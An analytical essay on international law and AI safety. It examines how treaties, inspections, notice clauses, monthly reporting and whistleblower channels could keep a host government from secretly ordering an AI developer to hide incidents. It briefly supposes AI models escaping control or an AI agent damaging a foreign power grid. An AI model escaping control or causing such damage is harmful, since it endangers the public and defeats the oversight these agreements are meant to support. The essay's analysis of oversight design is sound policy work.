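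Promises not to do something are generally harder to verify than promises to do it. A developer can prove that it ran a test by producing the records and letting someone repeat it, but it can't prove that nobody copied its weights or a deleted conversation. Attestation could provide useful evidence that one server's software doesn't save what users type, but an agency might have collected the same words from the network or from another company.

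The only direct evidence of a secret order may be a document and a few people who aren't allowed to talk about it. Inspectors can still look for its effects. If the order requires an altered public model, the model's fingerprint may change, and if it requires a huge training run, electricity use will rise. But if it requires one foreign official's chat history, the developer can comply in minutes and the instruments in the building will record nothing unusual.

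## What agreements between states can add

A treaty addresses the problem of secret orders by having the host state itself promise other states that its companies will behave in a certain way. The state then uses its power over those companies to enforce that behavior by law.

### Chemical plants and foreign inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies this method to private industry. Companies that make pesticides, dyes and plastics handle many of the chemicals that go into nerve agents, so a ban on state arsenals alone would leave a large gap. Article VII requires each member state to make it a crime for its people and companies to do anything the treaty forbids the state to do. Companies must declare their work with listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit the plants,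 with 48 hours' notice for one class of chemical and 120 hours for most others. Before the pandemic they made about 240 industrial visits a year.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons cannot by itself force an American factory to admit its inspectors. It relies on a US law, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. If a plant's owner won't let the inspectors in, US officials can ask a judge for a warrant, and an owner who still refuses breaks federal law.

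A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. To make these inspections acceptable to members, the treaty allows "managed access", under which the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, and have inspectors pick at random which buildings they enter. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

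Managed access would suit an AI lab quite well. The lab could cover the screens that show its training code and still let an inspector read the log of safety incidents, or ten entries the inspector picks at random.

Congress added an exception that the treaty doesn't contain. Section 307 of the 1998 Act lets the president refuse any inspection that he determines "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The section requires no evidence and gives judges no role. The Act also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. No president is publicly known to have used section 307, and its defenders can argue that the Senate would not have accepted the treaty without such protection. But any other member could claim the same right, and a state hiding something would have the most reason to use it.

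No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, so these inspections have done little to test any of this. The routine system has worked much better against companies than against governments. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found its air force responsible for several chemical attacks after it joined. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it.

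On the earlier figures, a developer that merely says it won't comply with a government order, and that might also change its mind, has a 61% chance of keeping its promise for five years. If a treaty and its national law cut the yearly risk of a change of mind from 5% to 1% but left the government's powers alone, that chance would rise to 76%. Governments know how to do this part, which means making companies comply with the law. If the treaty also cut the yearly risk of an order from 5% to 2%, the developer's chance of keeping its promise would rise to 87%.

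### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also requires each member to prohibit and prevent the banned work on its territory. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s. It was officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, but its institutes developed biological weapons for the military. They also did some real civilian work, which made the cover convincing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director, put Biopreparat's staff at more than 30,000.

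In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign inspector had a right to visit the plant. A state that didn't believe the explanation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The programme came to light mainly because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. British and American officials visited four sites in January 1991, and their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. A three-way agreement that year opened some non-military sites to visits, but the visits had petered out by the mid-1990s, with the military sites still closed.

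The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Biopreparat program doesn't show that treaties can't restrain a determined state. It is better evidence that the national laws a treaty requires give no protection when the government is the offender, because the only body that could prosecute Biopreparat's institutes was the one giving them orders. A foreign government dealing with a nominally private AI lab would need to know who directs the lab's work as well as what its safety policy contains. An AI developer could also keep a violation secret far more easily. Biopreparat employed thousands of people and ran for about 15 years before a senior defector exposed it, while an order to stop sending incident reports might involve a dozen people.

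### What governments have agreed about AI

No existing AI arrangement resembles the chemical treaty. The four that matter most here are all political promises, which no court can enforce.

| Arrangement | Who made promises | Does it cover a breach the host state orders? | What another government would learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies in the end | No | What companies publish |
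| Network of AI institutes, November 2024 | Government bodies in nine countries and the EU | No | Methods and results that members choose to share |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | States and companies | No | "Non-sensitive" test findings |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments | Not in the published wording | Whatever the other government decides to report |

At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Roughly a dozen companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. The promise to stop held up least well, since pledges to pause were later weakened, while the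 frameworks lasted and contributed to legislation.

Under the Seoul text, companies should also share information too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". That is sensible if the danger is a reckless company, but if the home government has ordered the breach, the company would be sending evidence of it to the government responsible.

The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include the American, British, Japanese and Korean institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which drops the word "safety". Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, so no company or government had to grant access. The members want comparable methods, and the network helps with that. But it is a forum for technical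 cooperation, so when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, AISI, the institute could not use the network to demand a reason.

The Paris Call goes further on paper. The nine states on the later list of signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions but didn't sign, and that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

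The text is firmest on testing, where the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository. It is weakest on incidents, where they only see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", in the version that Government.nl published. That version also lists verification among the urgent priorities, without specifying who would verify what. The version the Prime Minister of Canada posted a day earlier doesn't list verification.

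Under the Paris Call, governments also commit to offer "secure and confidential channels" where employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This is the Call's most useful clause against a compelled breach, because the person who knows about a secret order is usually an employee. The clause doesn't limit the channels to a government's own citizens, so an OpenAI engineer in California could perhaps use a British channel. Britain's promise not to retaliate wouldn't bind the American government, which could still prosecute the engineer.

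### Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI", because President Trump dislikes the term "AI".

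In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower agreement than Bessent does, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

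An incident channel between the two governments is worth having. If an American AI agent accidentally damaged a Chinese power grid, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. The channel would help little if a government forced a developer to break a safety commitment, because only the governments would use it. A government that had ordered a company to hide an incident would also decide whether to report it to the other side.

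### The American bills as implementing law

A treaty on AI would need something like the 1998 chemical weapons statute. The United States has no such law for AI, but it has an informal system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of the release of new frontier models without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. By mid-October it hadn't published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign institute therefore can't tell whether its American partners have already been instructed not to deal with it.

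*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would give the system a legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

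Incident reporting is the part of FRONTIER most relevant to a treaty. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill's July version, explains that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that three of the four definitions of such an incident require no actual harm. A foreign institute would want reports of the same near misses. The July text defined catastrophic risk much more narrowly, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

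A federal duty to report would create a dated record in Washington of each incident, whereas an informal system leaves fewer records. If the government later ordered a developer to hide something from Britain, a future administration or congressional committee could still find that record.

In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would mean that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". People in other countries would then have to rely on the American government's promise, and all three bills make developers accountable to that government. The legal research group LawAI describes a section of an older draft that tells two federal bodies to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments on AI research, which falls well short of a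 duty to report to them.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The host state would therefore gain a new power over developers before the safety duties that justify it took effect. None of the bills has passed, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass by early January, when the current Congress ends.

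### Clauses for a compelled breach

Suppose an American developer has agreed to tell AISI within 72 hours whenever one of its models escapes control or causes serious damage. The American government then secretly orders the developer to stop reporting and forbids it to mention the order. Suppose also that the two countries have a treaty. Five clauses might help, and this example shows how much each would do.

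The most obvious addition is a pledge by each state not to order or pressure a developer to break the duties listed in the treaty. The pledge has to cover pressure as well as orders, because OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a mere request. States have accepted similar limits on their own powers before. Members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, may not, with some exceptions, demand a foreign company's source code as a condition of letting it sell software in their markets.

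In the example, the American government has broken the pledge, but that helps the developer only if the pledge is part of American law. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaty obligations don't bind American courts until Congress passes a law implementing them. With such a law, the developer could ask a judge to cancel the order, in a closed hearing if necessary. Without one, the developer must obey the order however clearly the treaty forbids it, and if it obeys, Britain still learns nothing.

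A notice clause would be less demanding than a ban on conflicting orders and might achieve more. A state could still give such an order, but it would have to tell the affected government within a few days. It would not have to give the reason. In this case, the United States would tell Britain that the reporting channel had closed, and AISI would know to stop treating a lack of reports as a good sign.

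A government that wants to cheat will not send notice of a secret order, so the treaty should make silence suspicious by requiring the developer to report every month, even when nothing has happened. After a secret order, either the reports would stop and Britain would notice within weeks, or the government would have to make the developer send false ones. As with warrant canaries, a false report is probably harder to compel than silence, and someone at the company would have to sign it.

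Without monthly reports, how much a quiet period reveals depends on how often incidents usually occur. If a developer usually has two reportable incidents a month, occurring independently, the chance of three quiet months by luck is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, so a sudden silence would be strong evidence that something had changed. If it usually has one a year, the chance is e^(−0.25), or about 78%, so a quiet quarter would be almost no evidence of a change.

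Protected channels would let evaluators and staff tell the foreign institute what they know. If 15 people know about the order and each has the earlier 1% chance of reporting it, AISI has a 14% chance of hearing about it. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5%, AISI's chance would rise to 54%. For that, the clause must protect people from prosecution under secrecy laws as well as from losing their jobs, and the Paris Call's non-American signatories can't offer that much protection to someone in California. The clause should cover evaluators too. OPCW inspectors have immunities like those of diplomats, and an AISI tester in San Francisco would need something similar to be protected from demands for their notes.

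The host state could respond by telling fewer people. If only two lawyers knew the order existed and everyone else believed the company had changed its policy, the chance that someone would report it would fall to about 10%, even with whistleblower protection. Governments could also fairly object that spies might use a channel meant for whistleblowers. One answer is to protect only reports about the incident and the order, excluding how the military uses the model.

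No government will sign a treaty without a security exception, so the wording of that exception determines whether the other clauses have any effect. Section 307 of the chemical weapons statute is a poor model because the president alone decides when it applies. An exception modelled on managed access would let the state withhold details of an incident but not the fact that it had happened. It would expire after, say, 90 days unless a cabinet member renewed it. In the example, AISI would learn the date of an incident and that Washington was withholding the rest. That would be enough for AISI to start checking British systems for the same fault.

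Incidents on classified military networks are harder for the treaty to cover, because even learning that one happened might help an enemy. The treaty could exclude those networks and list the excluded contracts in advance, so that a government couldn't add a contract later to hide an embarrassing incident.

Someone also has to judge whether a state is using the exception honestly. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over transit, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could review whether a real emergency existed when a state invoked national security. The United States rejects that view, saying each state judges its own security needs. It would probably say the same about AI.

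The last clause lets the injured state suspend its own obligations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already allows this after a serious breach, but Britain would first have to show that a breach had occurred. A gag order is meant to keep Britain from showing this, so the treaty should tie suspension to something Britain can see, such as a monthly report that is missing and still unexplained after 30 days.

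Britain could then stop telling American agencies about the flaws its own testers find, or stop buying the developer's models for government use. The second penalty gives the company a commercial reason to fight the order. The chemical treaty uses trade similarly. Since 2000 it has barred members from trading certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. But the leverage depends on the market. Britain would hesitate to give up the best American models over a missing report, and the EU could make the threat more credibly. A total suspension would also end whatever reporting remained, so the penalties should start small.

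### Would states agree to any of this?

Sceptics of such agreements have plenty of evidence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. An agreement can't bind a state that won't sign it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation, partly because it feared for its companies' trade secrets and its biodefence work. Both objections apply more strongly to AI labs. This record fits Reiter's finding that states avoid tying their hands. Xi's support for cooperation also commits Beijing to little as long as it doesn't have to open a Chinese lab to inspectors.

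Even a signed treaty may fail in a crisis, when the host state is most likely to order a breach and the penalty for breaking the treaty looks small. An American president can usually withdraw from a treaty without asking Congress, and a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. A sceptic can argue that if state compulsion makes a company's promise unreliable, a treaty only replaces it with an unreliable promise from the same state.

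Rivals have accepted intrusive terms when both sides gained. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by a private company, Hercules. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, but by then the treaty had protected both sides for three decades. Because the accusation was public, America's allies could plan for what came next.

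In 1972 the two powers had also promised not to use deliberate concealment to stop each other's satellites from monitoring them. The notice clause is similar. Each side kept its weapons programmes and its other secrets, and gave up only the right to hide what the other needed to count. A government that accepted a notice clause for AI could still give the order but could not hide it from one partner. Reiter's states prefer this kind of flexible commitment. In the earlier example, ending the secrecy would remove more than half of the loss from a breach.

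The sceptics are probably right that Washington and Beijing won't sign a general pledge against compelled breaches soon, but other governments could start without them. France is home to Mistral, Canada to Cohere and Britain to Google DeepMind, and all three governments have signed the Paris Call. They could agree to tell each other about conflicting orders, which would take little effort and would show how often they issue such orders. The agreement would also be a real concession, because the three have some of the strongest powers of compulsion outside the United States and China, including Britain's secret notices. It would leave Anthropic and OpenAI under American law, and AISI would still have to ask why a report had not arrived.
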